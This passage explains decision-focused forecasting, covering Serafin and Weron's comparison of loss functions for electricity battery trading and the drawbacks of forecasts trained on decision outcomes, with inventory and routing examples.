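Serafin and Weron tested five loss functions for electricity trading: squared error, absolute error, symmetric MAPE, quantile loss and a new directional loss. They fitted regression models to German prices and simulated a battery's trades from 2021 to 2024. The directional loss adds a penalty when the forecast $\hat y$ of the difference between two hours' prices has the wrong sign:

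$$|y-\hat y| + \max(0,\,-3y\hat y)$$

If the actual difference is 2, forecasts of 6 and −2 are both off by 4. The first has a directional loss of 4, and the second has a loss of 16, because it would lead the trader to buy in the more expensive hour. (These values are in the standardized units used to fit the model. Serafin and Weron chose the factor of 3 arbitrarily.)

The directional loss did well, but no loss function was best throughout. With an operating cost of 50 euros per cycle, the directional loss led to the highest total profits in 2023 and 2024. In 2022, when the energy crisis made prices extremely volatile, models fitted with squared error earned the most at operating costs of both 50 and 100 euros. With no operating cost, the models that traded most often earned the most, including those fitted with symmetric MAPE, which did badly when trading was expensive.

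The ranking also depended on the measure of profit. Serafin and Weron prefer profit per trade and the Sharpe ratio. By those measures, the directional loss and the quantile loss at low quantiles were most consistently the best. With a cost of 100 euros and high thresholds, the best models earned about 85 euros per trade in 2022 and 55 in 2024. But profit per trade favors models that trade rarely. An owner would rather make 100 trades that earn 60 euros each than a single trade that earns 85, unless trading has other costs that the calculation leaves out.

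### What a decision-trained forecast can't do

A forecast trained for ordering stock is a poor basis for a budget. In the example of lognormal demand, a finance department that used the most profitable order as its sales forecast would overestimate sales by 34 percent. Kourentzes and colleagues note that their method produces different forecasts for the same product when the target service level changes. They see this as an advantage because each forecast suits its purpose, but departments with different purposes then need separate forecasts.

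The predictions can also be hard to interpret. In the route example, SPO+ is zero whether the model predicts 40 and 50 minutes or 140 and 150. Training doesn't keep the times realistic, so a customer can't use the predictions to tell when the driver will arrive, and a manager can't check the model by comparing them with the actual times.

Training on decisions may also need more data. Once a model chooses the right route for a day by a wide enough margin, training on that day no longer changes the model, whereas training on squared error would still use the day to improve the predicted times. Hirsch and Ziel found that very different forecasts can earn the same profit, which is a weakness of profit as a measure, and they suggest that this may also make profit difficult to train on.

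Finally, a model trained for one set of costs may be wrong for another. In the lognormal example, the order that was most profitable when the product cost 2 made a loss when it cost 7. After such a rise, a shop would have to retrain a model that forecasts only the 0.8 quantile, but it could read the new quantile from a model that forecasts the whole distribution.
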